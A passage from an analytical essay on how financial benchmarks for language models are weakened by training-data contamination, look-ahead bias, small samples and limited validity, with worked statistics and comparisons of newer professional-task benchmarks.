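*Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) gives September 2021 as the end of the training data for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. By then the Australian credit records had been public for 34 years, the German ones for 27, FPB for about eight and the loan agreements for six. Two of the share price datasets, ACL18 and CIKM18, date from 2018. The labels for FOMC and FiNER-ORD first appeared in 2023, too late to be in that training data.

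Training data can include the text of a test item without its label. Statements by the US central bank were online long before 2021, but they don't show which sentences a team of researchers would later label hawkish. For the share price items, however, the label is a historical fact, so ordinary financial news can contain it.

PIXIU's release in 2023 made contamination more likely for every later model. Xie and colleagues published FLARE's test items as finished prompts with answers, so a company that collects text from the web could have picked up the whole test in the form evaluators use.

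Among FLARE's own results, GPT-4's MCC of 0.47 on the Australian credit data looks most like contamination, because the records are written in meaningless symbols. GPT-4 may have memorised some of the records, or learned from tutorials about the dataset which symbols go with good customers. Researchers could check by renaming the symbols and reordering the attributes. A conventional program trained on the altered records would do as well as before, but the MCC of a model that relied on memory should drop to about zero.

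### ChatGPT on public and unreleased data

Shah and Chava (2023), in *Zero is Not Hero Yet*, compared ChatGPT with RoBERTa, a much smaller general model, on four financial tasks. They tested ChatGPT zero-shot and fine-tuned RoBERTa separately for each task. They ran every model themselves, which avoids the problem of copied scores. For three of the tasks, they averaged the results over three random splits of the data. The scores are weighted F1:

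| Task | Labels public at the time | ChatGPT | Best RoBERTa | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (unanimous FPB sentences) | Yes, for years | 0.893 | 0.976 | 8.3 |
| Central bank statements (FOMC) | No | 0.584 | 0.699 | 11.5 |
| Names in news (FiNER-ORD) | Not before 2023 | 0.851 | 0.975 | 12.5 |
| Claims in analyst reports | No | 0.814 | 0.964 | 15.1 |

In the claims task, a model classifies a sentence as either making a measurable financial claim, such as a profit forecast, or only reporting facts. Shah and Chava had not released that dataset, and they finished the FOMC tests before releasing the FOMC labels.

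The results fit contamination well. ChatGPT came closest to RoBERTa on the only dataset whose labels could have been in its training data, and trailed RoBERTa most on one that nobody outside the research team could download. Shah and Chava mention contamination as a possible explanation but say their study does not investigate it.

The four tasks differ in too many other ways to draw conclusions from the gaps. Web text contains many labelled examples of sentiment, such as product reviews with star ratings. The distinction between a claim and a fact is more of a convention. RoBERTa learned it from 1,715 labelled sentences, while ChatGPT had only a one-line definition. The prompt for the claims task also included an instruction to act as an "expert sentence sentiment classifier", apparently left over from the sentiment prompt. On FiNER-ORD, ChatGPT gave no usable label for 17.6% of the test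 items, so part of that gap comes from the output format.

The order of the gaps also depends on the measure. ChatGPT's shortfall from a perfect score is 4.4 times RoBERTa's on sentiment, 5.2 times on claims and only 1.4 times on the central bank statements. By this measure, ChatGPT came closest to RoBERTa on a dataset that it cannot have seen.

Dolly, an open general model that Shah and Chava also tested, had the opposite pattern to ChatGPT, scoring 0.11 on the public sentiment data and 0.53 on the unreleased claims. Contamination can't explain that difference, so the tasks or the way models respond to the prompts must be able to cause large differences between datasets. ChatGPT's scores also vary within a single task. Xie and colleagues used a different prompt on FOMC and report 0.64 for ChatGPT, almost 6 points above Shah and Chava's result.

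If ChatGPT memorised FPB's labels, it did so incompletely. It scored 0.89 on sentences that all the annotators had labelled the same way, and a model that could recall all the labels would have scored close to 1.

A better experiment would hold the task constant. Researchers could collect news sentences published after ChatGPT's training, have annotators label them by FPB's rules, and test ChatGPT and RoBERTa on both the old and new sentences. If the new sentences were simply harder, both models' scores would fall. A drop for ChatGPT alone would be good evidence that it had seen the old labels.

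### How detection works

The most direct way to find contamination is to search the training data for the test items. Outsiders can't do this for GPT-4 or most other commercial models because the companies don't publish the data. Singh (2026) points out in *LeakScale* that even when the data is available, a search for exact matches misses paraphrases and translations.

A second approach is to give the model the beginning of a test item and ask for the rest. If the model completes an obscure sentence word for word, the sentence was almost certainly in its training data. Failure to complete it is much weaker evidence that the sentence was absent, because a model can learn the link between a sentence and its label without being able to reproduce either.

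Other methods use the probabilities that a model assigns to a text. A common measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

Low perplexity means that a model predicts a text well. Training on the text lowers perplexity, but so does training on similar texts. Loan agreements and gold headlines are so repetitive that a new one may have perplexity as low as one in the training data. Some methods therefore use only the least likely tokens in a passage, such as an unusual name or figure, because these are hard for a model to predict unless it was trained on the text.

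For a contest based on FinBen, Xie and colleagues compared each model's perplexity on the training set and the test set. A much higher perplexity on the test set suggests that the model trained only on the permitted material, while a small difference counts as a sign of cheating.

Suppose an honest entrant fine-tunes a model on the training set, and its perplexity is 12 on that set and 15 on the test set. If the entrant had secretly trained on both sets, both perplexities might be 12. But a general model trained on neither set could have a perplexity of 20 on both, so the difference would again be zero. The method therefore makes sense for entrants who fine-tuned on the training set, but it would wrongly flag an uncontaminated zero-shot model.

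Membership inference methods try to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) examines their limits in financial forecasting, where the aim is to filter out predictions based on memorized data.

A positive result still doesn't show how much the score changed. Singh measured that directly, but on programming tasks rather than financial ones. Each of the 2,048 tasks had four possible answers, and the correct one depended on a private list that the model could not work out by reasoning. Singh trained two copies of each model, one on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest, so for every task one copy had seen the answer and the other had not.

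Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, from a base of about 25%. The gain was almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks, and it was still 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh also changed their structure. Rewriting FLARE's instructions would therefore probably not remove the effect of contamination.

The experiment also shows that a model may not use every answer it has seen. Accuracy reached only 28% to 36%, even though the training repeated each answer 64 times, in two formats. Singh applied the extra training at partial strength. The size of the gain depends on that setting, so it can't be used to correct FPB or FinQA scores.

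### What near-chance share price forecasts show

FLARE's share price tasks look reassuring at first, because a model that knew the outcomes should have done much better than the models did. The table gives the accuracy and then the MCC, which is 0 for guessing, of GPT-4 and three methods that are not language models:

| Method | BigData22 | ACL18 | CIKM18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.54 / 0.03 | 0.52 / 0.02 | 0.57 / 0.02 |
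| Logistic regression | 0.53 / 0.02 | 0.52 / 0.04 | 0.53 / −0.04 |
| XGBoost | 0.52 / −0.04 | 0.49 / −0.02 | 0.58 / 0.07 |
| SLOT | 0.55 / 0.10 | 0.59 / 0.21 | 0.56 / 0.09 |

Logistic regression is a simple statistical method, XGBoost combines many decision trees, and SLOT is a specialised program that learns from tweets as well as prices. All three learned from past examples, whereas GPT-4 had none.

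GPT-4's results are no better than guessing. For a model without skill, the margin of error of the MCC is roughly 1.96/√*n*, which is 0.05 for BigData22, 0.03 for ACL18 and 0.06 for CIKM18. GPT-4's MCC is within this margin on all three datasets. Its accuracy of 0.57 on CIKM18 looks better than chance only because one answer is more common than the other.

GPT-4 may be bad at forecasting, or the input may contain almost nothing to forecast from. Investors read the same tweets and price tables, and if they act on them quickly, the price already reflects that information by the time the model has to predict the next movement. In that case, an excellent analyst would also score close to 50%, and the test could not distinguish the analyst's skill from random guessing.

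SLOT's MCC of 0.21 on 3,720 items is far outside the margin of error, so SLOT seems to have found some pattern in the input that GPT-4 missed. But researchers who develop such programs often try many versions on the same few datasets, and a version that works well on one period may fail on the next. SLOT's MCC is also only about half as high on the other two datasets. The three datasets probably contain some usable information, but too little for GPT-4's failure on them to be good evidence about its financial reasoning in general.

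A near-chance score does not rule out look-ahead bias. If a model remembers a share *r* of the outcomes and guesses the rest, with rises and falls in the right proportion, its MCC will be about *r*. GPT-4's MCC of 0.03 on BigData22 would then correspond to remembering 3% of the outcomes, or about 44 of the 1,470 items. At the upper end of the margin of error, it would be 8%, or about 118 items.

GPT-4 may also have learned some of the outcomes without using them in its forecasts. The prompt contains a table of unexplained numbers and a request for a forecast, and a news archive would not present Boeing's closing price that way. A different prompt, such as a direct question about what happened to Boeing's shares on that date, might elicit more of what the model learned.

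### Recall of past prices

Alejandro Lopez-Lira, a co-author of both PIXIU and FinBen, later worked with Tang and Zhu on *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025). They asked a language model for specific past values of economic and financial variables. The model often gave the exact values for dates before the end of its training data. Neither masking details in the input nor telling the model to ignore anything after a certain date prevented this.

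A model can be prompted to pretend that it is 2019, but its parameters still reflect what it learned about 2020. This is a problem for many financial backtests, in which researchers run a trading method on past data to see how it would have performed.

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, tested for look-ahead bias with events that nobody could have predicted from the input. For example, if a model reads an earnings call from the summer of 2019 and lists a coronavirus among the company's risks, that information must have come from outside the call. They found look-ahead bias in predictions of companies' risks from earnings calls and of election winners from candidates' biographies. The later conference version also discusses the limits of using prompts to fix the problem.

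The test in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* needs no unpredictable events. The researchers first ask the model to recall only the direction of an outcome, and estimate the probability that it can do so. They then run a regression, which in simplified form is:

outcome = *a* + *b* × forecast + *c* × recall + *d* × (forecast × recall) + error

*d* is zero if the model forecasts equally well whether or not it can recall the outcome. A positive *d* means that it forecasts better when recall is likely, and that some of its apparent forecasting skill comes from memory.

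*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) estimates how likely each prompt is to have been in the model's training data, and checks whether forecasts are more accurate for prompts that are more likely to have been there. It applies the test to forecasts of share returns from news headlines and of companies' investment spending from earnings calls.

Either test could mislead if the events that models have memorized best are also the easiest to predict. Takeovers, for instance, get a lot of coverage and have a fairly obvious effect on the share price of the company being bought. Forecasts would then be more accurate for those events even without look-ahead bias. Comparing events of the same kind would reduce this problem.

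### Hiding the company's name

Glasserman and Lin tried to remove the bias by hiding the company's identity. They had GPT-3.5 judge whether headlines were good or bad for a company's share price, then simulated buying shares after good news and selling them short after bad news (a short sale earns money when the price falls). They repeated the test after replacing the company's name with "Blahblahblah" and also replacing the names of well-known products, because a headline about a new iPhone is obviously about Apple.

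Glasserman and Lin expected two effects. Look-ahead bias should raise simulated returns, because GPT-3.5's training data might include what happened after the headline. They call the other effect distraction, meaning that general knowledge about a company interferes with the model's assessment of the headline. In their example, a headline announces that Google will publish its quarterly results the next day. The news is neutral, but a model that associates Google with success might classify it as good.

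Glasserman and Lin used two collections, of 129,431 and 181,908 headlines. For headlines from January 2015 to September 2021, within GPT-3.5's training period, trading on the masked versions earned higher returns than trading on the originals. The difference was especially large for big companies, about which the training data presumably contained more information. Glasserman and Lin conclude that distraction lowered returns more than look-ahead bias raised them. For headlines from October 2021 to December 2022, after the training period, the difference between masked and original headlines was no longer statistically significant overall.

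Look-ahead bias may still have been present, because the experiment measures only the sum of the two effects. A large benefit from look-ahead bias could be hidden by an even larger loss from distraction. The same could be true of GPT-4's share price forecasts in FLARE, where the prompt includes the company's stock symbol and the date.

Masking was also incomplete. One headline still mentioned a profit fall "Amid Pandemic", which reveals the approximate date. Another, about merger talks between AMD and Xilinx, had AMD masked but still named Xilinx, and a model could probably work out the masked company from that. Masking can improve a model's reading of a headline and still leave enough information to recognise the event, so the results of Glasserman and Lin are compatible with the finding by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu that masking does not stop recall.

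A more thorough solution is to train a separate model for each period, using only older text. Glasserman and Lin considered this computationally infeasible. Researchers have since done it with models of about a billion parameters, but those are too small to show how GPT-4 would have performed without knowledge of later events.

### FinBen's trading test

In FinTrade, FinBen's simulated trading test, a program called FinMem gives a language model past prices and news for one company, along with notes on the model's earlier decisions. The model then has to buy, sell or hold. Xie and colleagues ran the test on ten stocks, including Tesla, Apple and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

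Their main measure is the Sharpe ratio, the return per unit of risk. The published figures fit this formula:

Sharpe ratio = √252 × average daily return / standard deviation of daily returns

The factor √252 converts the daily ratio to an annual one, since a year has about 252 trading days. The table gives averages over the ten stocks, with the published 95% margins for the Sharpe ratio, and the results for Tesla alone:

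| Strategy | Average return | Average Sharpe ratio | Tesla return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28.2% | 1.51 ± 1.08 | 68.3% |
| Gemini | 15.0% | 1.03 ± 1.24 | −0.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.0% | 0.52 ± 1.48 | −31.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 0.15 ± 0.82 | 25.2% |
| Buy and hold | −4.0% | 0.02 ± 0.87 | −25.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | −2.6% | −0.04 ± 1.19 | −16.4% |
| GPT-4o | −5.5% | −0.19 ± 0.84 | −0.9% |

Xie and colleagues describe GPT-4's performance as exceptional. GPT-4 had a higher Sharpe ratio than buy and hold on all ten stocks, which is more impressive than the overlapping margins in the table suggest. If it had an even chance of winning on each stock and the stocks were independent, it would win on all ten about once in a thousand tries.

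But the stocks were not independent. Nine of the ten companies are American, many are in technology, and the simulation covers the same period for all of them. A model that happened to sell before a general fall in technology shares would have gained on most of the stocks at once.

The trading period was also short. FinTrade contains a year of data, but the published returns and Sharpe ratios are consistent with each other only if trading lasted 126 days, or half a year. The agent may have used the other half to build up its memory. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio measured over *T* years is about 1/√*T*, or 1.4 for a single stock over half a year. GPT-4's ratio of 2.89 on Tesla, its best result, is therefore only about two standard errors above zero.

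GPT-3.5's half-year return on Tesla shows that such a figure can come from a single decision. Buying and holding the stock lost 25.2137%, and GPT-3.5 gained exactly 25.2137%, with the same daily volatility. It almost certainly sold Tesla short at the start and kept that position until the end.

Look-ahead bias could also have helped, because the simulation uses past prices and news and the prompts concern famous companies. GPT-4 gained 68% on a stock that fell, as a trader who already knew the outcome might. However, GPT-4o is newer and should have known at least as much about the period, yet it did worse than GPT-4 on eight of the ten stocks. This suggests that knowledge of the outcomes was not the main cause of GPT-4's success.

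The remaining explanations for GPT-4's lead are luck, skill and differences in how the two models react to the prompt. The prompt mistakenly includes the same instruction, to be "a risk-seeking investor", whether the model's cumulative return is positive, zero or negative. The instruction for negative returns was presumably meant to call for caution, and the models may have responded differently to the odd wording. Running GPT-4 several times on later data would show whether its lead was more than luck.

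### Tests on events after training

The most reliable protection against both leaks is to ask about events that have not happened yet. Guo and colleagues included two such tasks in BizFinBench.v2. In the first, models predicted the closing prices of 100 popular Chinese and US stocks between 5 November and 24 December 2025, using data from the previous month, including prices, news and forum posts. A prediction counted as correct if the actual price was within 1% of it.

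GPT-5's price predictions were right 32.1% of the time, about as often as those of two financial experts (32.3%), and the best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 36.9%. But a score of 32% is little evidence of forecasting skill, because repeating the previous day's closing price might do as well, and the published comparison doesn't include that baseline. If a stock's daily movements follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.4%, which is plausible for popular and volatile stocks, its price stays within 1% of the previous close on about 32% of days.

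Some of the other results can't reflect forecasting. With prompts for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5's score fell to 6.0% and Gemini 3's to 0.9%, far below what repeating the last price would probably score. The models may have answered in an unusable format.

Live tests also provide less independent evidence than the number of questions suggests. The price task has 4,049 questions, so the usual formula gives a margin of error of only 1.4 points for a score of 32%. But the questions cover just seven weeks, with about 115 per trading day, and a surprise that moves the whole market can make most predictions for that day wrong. If results from the same day have a correlation of 0.1, the 4,049 questions provide as much evidence as about 320 independent ones, and the margin grows to 5 points.

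In the second live task, six models each managed a simulated portfolio of $10,000 from 19 November 2025 to 30 March 2026. They could trade once an hour, and the simulation included fees and the cost of moving the price. Guo and colleagues compared them with simple rules and with a fund that tracks the S&P 500:

| Strategy | Return | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|
| Five stocks with the strongest recent gains | 101.7% | 57% |
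| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.3% | 53% |
| Equal amounts in all stocks, adjusted quarterly | 33.0% | 9% |
| Equal amounts in all stocks, adjusted weekly | 22.4% | 3% |
| S&P 500 fund | 6.3% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −2.1% | 11% |
| Qwen3-Max | −3.8% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 | −6.6% | 13% |
| Grok 4 | −10.2% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | −13.8% | 16% |

Five of the six models lost money in a period when splitting it equally among the available stocks would have earned at least 22%. Look-ahead bias can't have distorted this poor result. DeepSeek-R1 did much better than the others, and Guo and colleagues credit it with "superior investment efficacy". But it was tested on only one portfolio over about four months, and at one point the portfolio had lost more than half of its peak value. Simply buying recent winners earned twice as much with a similar fall, so DeepSeek-R1 may just have taken large risks that happened to pay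 off.

Reliable evidence about trading takes years to collect. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of years of results. Most investors would be very happy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, but it takes almost four years of results before the measured ratio is likely to be two standard errors above zero. For daily predictions of whether a single stock will rise or fall, a margin of error of 2 percentage points requires about 2,400 independent predictions, or nine and a half years of trading days. Testing many stocks at once is faster, but only to the extent that they move independently.

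*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests whether models can nowcast, which means estimating economic indicators before their official release. As long as the figures are unpublished, the training data cannot contain the answers. However, a monthly indicator yields only twelve results a year, even fewer than share prices provide.

*How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) has the same difficulty with labour market data. The researchers focus on dates at or after the end of the models' training data, which is late 2023 for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, and acknowledge that this leaves few data points. They defend the choice partly by pointing out that language models can learn to do a task well from very few training examples, but this does not make a score based on a few test items more precise.

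A live test also becomes less reliable for later models once the outcomes are public, because those models may have trained on them. GPT-5's training data could not have included the closing prices of December 2025 when Guo and colleagues tested it, but the training data of a model trained in late 2026 might. Researchers therefore have to keep asking new questions, and they can compare an old model with a new one on those questions only if the old one is still available.

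## From a benchmark score to a claim of financial competence

Even a score free of these problems describes only a model's answers to one set of test items. A firm that wants to use the model has to assume the model will do about as well on the firm's own work, and that assumption needs evidence too. Researchers in educational testing have studied this problem for decades, because universities and licensing bodies use exam results to predict how people will perform elsewhere.

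### Four inferences from score to use

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The American standards for educational and psychological testing define validity more broadly, as the degree to which evidence and theory "support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests" (quoted in Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*). By this definition, a test's validity depends on how its scores are used, because the same score can justify one use and not another.

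Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, compare this with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. Doctors no longer widely recommend the test for screening, because levels are often high in men without cancer, which can lead to unnecessary biopsies. It is still useful for monitoring cancer after diagnosis.

Michael Kane, a researcher on educational testing, divided the path from a score to a decision into four inferences. They translate easily to a financial benchmark:

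| Inference | Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The score reflects the answers | A program marks a correct answer wrong because of its format |
| Generalisation | The answers represent the task | The model does worse on other questions of the same kind |
| Extrapolation | The task represents the work | The work requires skills that the questions leave out |
| Decision | The level of performance justifies the use | The remaining errors cost more than the model saves |

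*Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* describes Kane's method, in which the researcher states the intended use and every inference leading to it, then checks whether the evidence supports them. Cook and Hatala recommend starting with the most doubtful assumption. Otherwise, researchers may be tempted to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get. For example, adding a thousand test sentences would make a benchmark score more precise, but it would not make the test more like an analyst's daily work.

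Samuel Messick had earlier listed five kinds of evidence for validity. For a test of financial news, they would be:

- content: whether the sentences cover the kinds of news that matter
- response process: whether the model reads the sentence or recalls its label
- internal structure: whether items meant to test the same skill give consistent results
- relationships with other variables: whether models with higher scores also do better at monitoring real news
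- consequences: what happens when people act on the labels

The papers on FLARE and FinBen offer some evidence about the benchmarks' content, mainly that experts labelled much of the data and wrote the instructions, but almost none about how the scores relate to performance at work.

### A bank reads "0.94 on FPB"

Suppose a bank lends to several thousand companies and wants a model to label news about them as positive, negative or neutral for a weekly risk report. Someone at the bank reads that FinMA-7B scored 0.94 on FPB.

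The scoring inference is fairly safe, because FinMA answers with a single label that a program can read and most of the labels in the answer key are not debatable. The bank should still run the test itself, because the published scores for FinMA's 7B models on FPB range from 0.86 to 0.94.

The score also generalises, within narrow limits. With 970 test sentences, a score of 0.94 has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Because FinMA had trained on FPB, the score only predicts how well the model would label more news about companies listed in Helsinki by the same panel's conventions.

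Extrapolation to credit risk is much weaker. FPB's annotators judged how news might affect a company's share price, whereas a lender wants to know whether the company will repay its debts. If a company borrows heavily to buy back its own shares, the share price may rise while the loan becomes riskier. A model that had learned FPB's labels perfectly could call this news positive, and a risk report based on that label would show the risk falling when it had risen.

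The score also hides how well the model finds bad news, which is what a risk report is mostly for. FPB is roughly 59% neutral, 28% positive and 13% negative. Suppose a model labels all 970 sentences correctly except for 52 negative ones, which it calls neutral:

| Label | Sentences | Correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 572 | 572 | 0.957 |
| Positive | 272 | 272 | 1.000 |
| Negative | 126 | 74 | 0.740 |

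weighted F1 = (572 × 0.957 + 272 × 1.000 + 126 × 0.740) / 970 = 0.94

This model has the same score as FinMA-7B but misses 41% of the bad news. FinMA's errors probably aren't all on bad news, but the published score does not rule that out.

The decision inference depends on what the bank does with the labels. A wrong label does little harm if analysts read every item the model calls negative and spot-check the rest, but it can do real damage if it automatically cuts a borrower's credit limit. The inference also depends on how the bank finds bad news now. A model that finds 80% of it would be an improvement for a bank whose analysts have time to read only a tenth of the articles.

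The bank can test the weakest inference itself by having two of its risk analysts independently label recent news about its borrowers. If bad news is as common as in FPB, about 770 items would include 100 negative ones. A model that found 90 of those would have a recall of 90%, with a margin of about 6 points either way. The test would take a few days, and its result would be more useful for this decision than any published FPB score.

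### Validity in benchmark research

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from major machine-learning and language-processing conferences, narrowed them down with keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts assess the rest. The experts recorded how each paper defined the ability it tested, where its questions came from, how it scored the answers and what evidence it gave for its claims.

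| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability under test | 78.2% |
| Reused data from existing benchmarks, at least in part | 42.6% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Scored answers by exact match, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

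The last figure is generous because it counts papers that presented any such evidence, including some that only suggested their design better captured what users want. The experts also had to make difficult judgements. When two of them assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review shows what benchmark papers tend to leave out, but it did not test whether any benchmark predicts performance at work.

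Bean and colleagues advise developers to test separately whether a model can produce the required format, and to allow retries. For FLARE, such a test could have explained the zeros on ECTSum.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to estimate abilities from many benchmark scores at once. Psychologists do this with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that would explain why people who do well on one test also do well on another. When researchers apply it to language models, the main "ability" it finds is often little more than the model's size, because larger models do better on nearly everything. Kearns therefore included size in the calculation. In simplified form:

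ability = *a* + *b* × log(model size) + other differences between models

score = *c* + *d* × ability + measurement error

Kearns fitted this model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open general-purpose language models. The model described the scores more simply than ordinary factor analysis did. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting better than a method that uses language models' size and benchmark scores but ignores measurement error.

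All the data were benchmark scores, so the method can show that several tests measure something in common, but not that it is useful to an employer. Correlations between financial tests also call for caution. Two tests can rank models in much the same order because both measure financial skill, or because large models beat small ones on both.

### Tests closer to professional work

Professional exams are a natural next step after tests on single sentences. *FINESSE-Bench* (Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,680 multiple-choice questions in the style of the three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam and tested 31 models on them zero-shot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 90% right at Level 1 and 92% at Level 2. At Level 3, which covers portfolio management and private wealth planning, GLM-5 scored highest, with 84%.

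These results don't come from real exam papers, and the real Level III exam also has questions that require written answers. More fundamentally, an exam result may mean less for a model than for a person. A person who passes can usually also ask a colleague for a missing file or notice that a document is out of date, and employers rely on these abilities without testing them. Cook and Hatala point out that evidence of validity strictly applies only to the kind of test-taker it came from. Decades of experience with human candidates therefore can't establish what an exam score shows about a language model.

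*RealFin* tests whether a model can identify questions that lack the information needed to answer them, one of the skills that ordinary exam questions leave out. It takes 1,178 exam-style questions in English and Chinese and adds incomplete versions of many of them, for a total of 2,020 questions. One original question states that a bond's yield should fall by 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point). The incomplete version omits the size of the fall and asks for it, with 10, 20, 25 and 30 as options. GPT-5.1-mini chose 25 and gave its confidence as 85, although nothing in the question determines the answer.

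The researchers report that performance consistently drops when information is missing, but in some of their results it rises. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 78% on the complete English questions and 89% on the incomplete ones. On the Chinese questions, it scored 11% and 85%. A model that calls nearly every question unanswerable would produce scores like the Chinese ones, and a problem with the answer format might too. A better measure would give credit only if the model answered the complete version of a question correctly and recognised that the incomplete version had no answer.

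Consumers ask less technical questions, but errors can still be expensive. Saturn, a British company, tested 18 models on 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, mortgages, student loans and inheritance tax, and ran each question five times. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) reports that an average of 57% of answers contained mistakes. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that the figure rose to 88% on hard questions, which combine several tax rules and require precise figures. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, passed 61% of the time.

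An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, so many of the failures were incomplete answers rather than false ones. In Randall's breakdown, incomplete answers and omitted figures or deadlines made up about 56% of failures, or roughly 32% of all answers. Invented rules made up only 6% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers, but they may be the most dangerous errors. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Financial Times*'s coverage, describes an invented rule that borrowers can stop repaying a student loan by moving abroad, and a wrong explanation of a pension rule that could have cost the user £17,500 in tax.

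Finance Agent, a benchmark from the evaluation company Vals AI, tests financial research. A sample question in *Finance Agent v1.1* is how much the number of shares Netflix repurchased changed between the fourth quarters of 2023 and 2024. The arithmetic is no harder than in FinQA, but the model has to search for the company filings itself, unlike in FLARE. On 19 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the *Finance Agent* leaderboard for version 2.1 with 69.5%, taking about three and a half minutes and costing $4.83 per question.

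*DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a complete assignment. Its 21 tasks from private equity and investment banking take a professional 27.1 hours on average. Each comes with a short request and a "data room" of about 19 files, including spreadsheets, contracts and emails. In one task, an investment committee is about to discuss buying a company called Corliss. The seller wants $50.5 million at completion and another $3 million later if two products go into production. The model has to work out what the offer would cost, recommend a price and show how it got there.

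Graders check each result against an average of 84 criteria, covering the final figures, the use of evidence and the quality of judgement. GPT-6 Astra met 57.6% of them, the highest share of any model. *Finch*, an earlier test with a similar purpose, has 172 finance and accounting workflows involving large spreadsheets. GPT 5.1 Pro passed 38.4% of the workflows, but that model is several generations old.

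| Test | Items | What the model does | Grading | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPB in FLARE | 970 | Labels one sentence | Match with the key | 0.94 (FinMA-7B, 2023) |
| FINESSE-Bench, CFA-like Level 3 | 318 | Answers multiple-choice questions about a case | Another model compares the answer with the key | 84% (GLM-5) |
| RealFin, incomplete English questions | 457 | Recognises that information is missing | Accuracy | 90% (Claude Sonnet 3.5) |
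| Saturn | 121 | Advises a consumer | Every required point must be present | 61% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Finance Agent v2.1 | Private | Finds and analyses company information | Accuracy | 69.5% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| DeepFinance | 21 | Completes a deal assignment | Share of criteria met | 57.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The percentages are not comparable, because the grading differs so much. Suppose an answer has eight required points and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would score 90% by DeepFinance's method, but it would pass by Saturn's only if all eight were right, which happens 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time. The same answers could therefore be reported as 90% accuracy or a 57% failure rate.

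### Do scores on short tasks predict the rest?

No one seems to have published a correlation between FLARE scores and scores on Finance Agent, DeepFinance or Saturn's test. Few models have scores on both kinds of test, because most published FLARE results are for models from 2023 and the newer tests cover models from 2026.

The closest evidence comes from FINESSE-Bench, because Stanishevskii and colleagues also ran their 31 models on FinQA, ConvFinQA and the similar TAT-QA. The models' average scores on these three public datasets correlate at 0.81 with their average scores on the exam-like questions, but the correlation falls to 0.67 without Fino1-8B and GigaChat3-10B, which came last on both sets of questions.

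A similar score on the public datasets can also hide a large difference elsewhere:

| Model | Public datasets | Exam-like questions | Trading and technical analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7% | 87.6% | 82.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 86.9% | 86.4% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.1% | 82.7% | 78.5% |
| Fin-R1 | 85.7% | 56.5% | 52.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 85.6% | 57.5% | 58.9% |
| Fino1-8B | 79.7% | 46.6% | 43.7% |

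DeepSeek-R1 and the finance-tuned Fin-R1 score less than half a point apart on the public datasets but 26 points apart on the exam-like questions. One reason is that the public datasets no longer separate models well. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-235B, a general model with about thirty times as many parameters, differ by 1.7 points on the public datasets and by 15 on the exam-like questions.

Kearns's warning about size applies here too, since the correlation could partly reflect a general advantage of large models. The exam-like questions are also short, so even a perfect correlation would only be evidence about exam performance and wouldn't show whether a model could do a week's work on an acquisition.

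Scores on the tests that are closer to real financial work don't clearly agree with each other either. Thirteen models appear under the same name on the DeepFinance and Finance Agent leaderboards, and their scores on the two correlate at only about 0.2. GPT-6 Astra is first on DeepFinance and 31st on Finance Agent. Inkling 2 Small is sixth on Finance Agent with 67.5% but meets only 29.8% of DeepFinance's criteria.

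With only thirteen models, the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.4 to 0.7, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. The models may also have run with different tools and settings. Still, these two leaderboards offer little support for the idea that a single financial competence shows up in every test. Finding facts in filings and making consistent judgements over a long assignment may be largely separate skills.

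### Errors that short items cannot reveal

Scores on short tasks may predict performance on long ones poorly, partly because errors accumulate. A model that is right 94% of the time on single steps would complete twenty steps without a mistake only about 29% of the time (0.94²⁰), if its errors were independent and it never corrected them. A good agent can check its work and may do better, but a single-step score doesn't measure whether a model does this.

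Some errors can occur only when a model has to choose its inputs. In a DeepFinance task about lending, agents correctly calculated how much a company could borrow, but started from the wrong earnings figure. In another, about royalties on a drug, they applied the payment rules correctly to a forecast that left out a sales channel. FinQA tests whether a model can pick the right number from a page, but the page is always relevant and correct.

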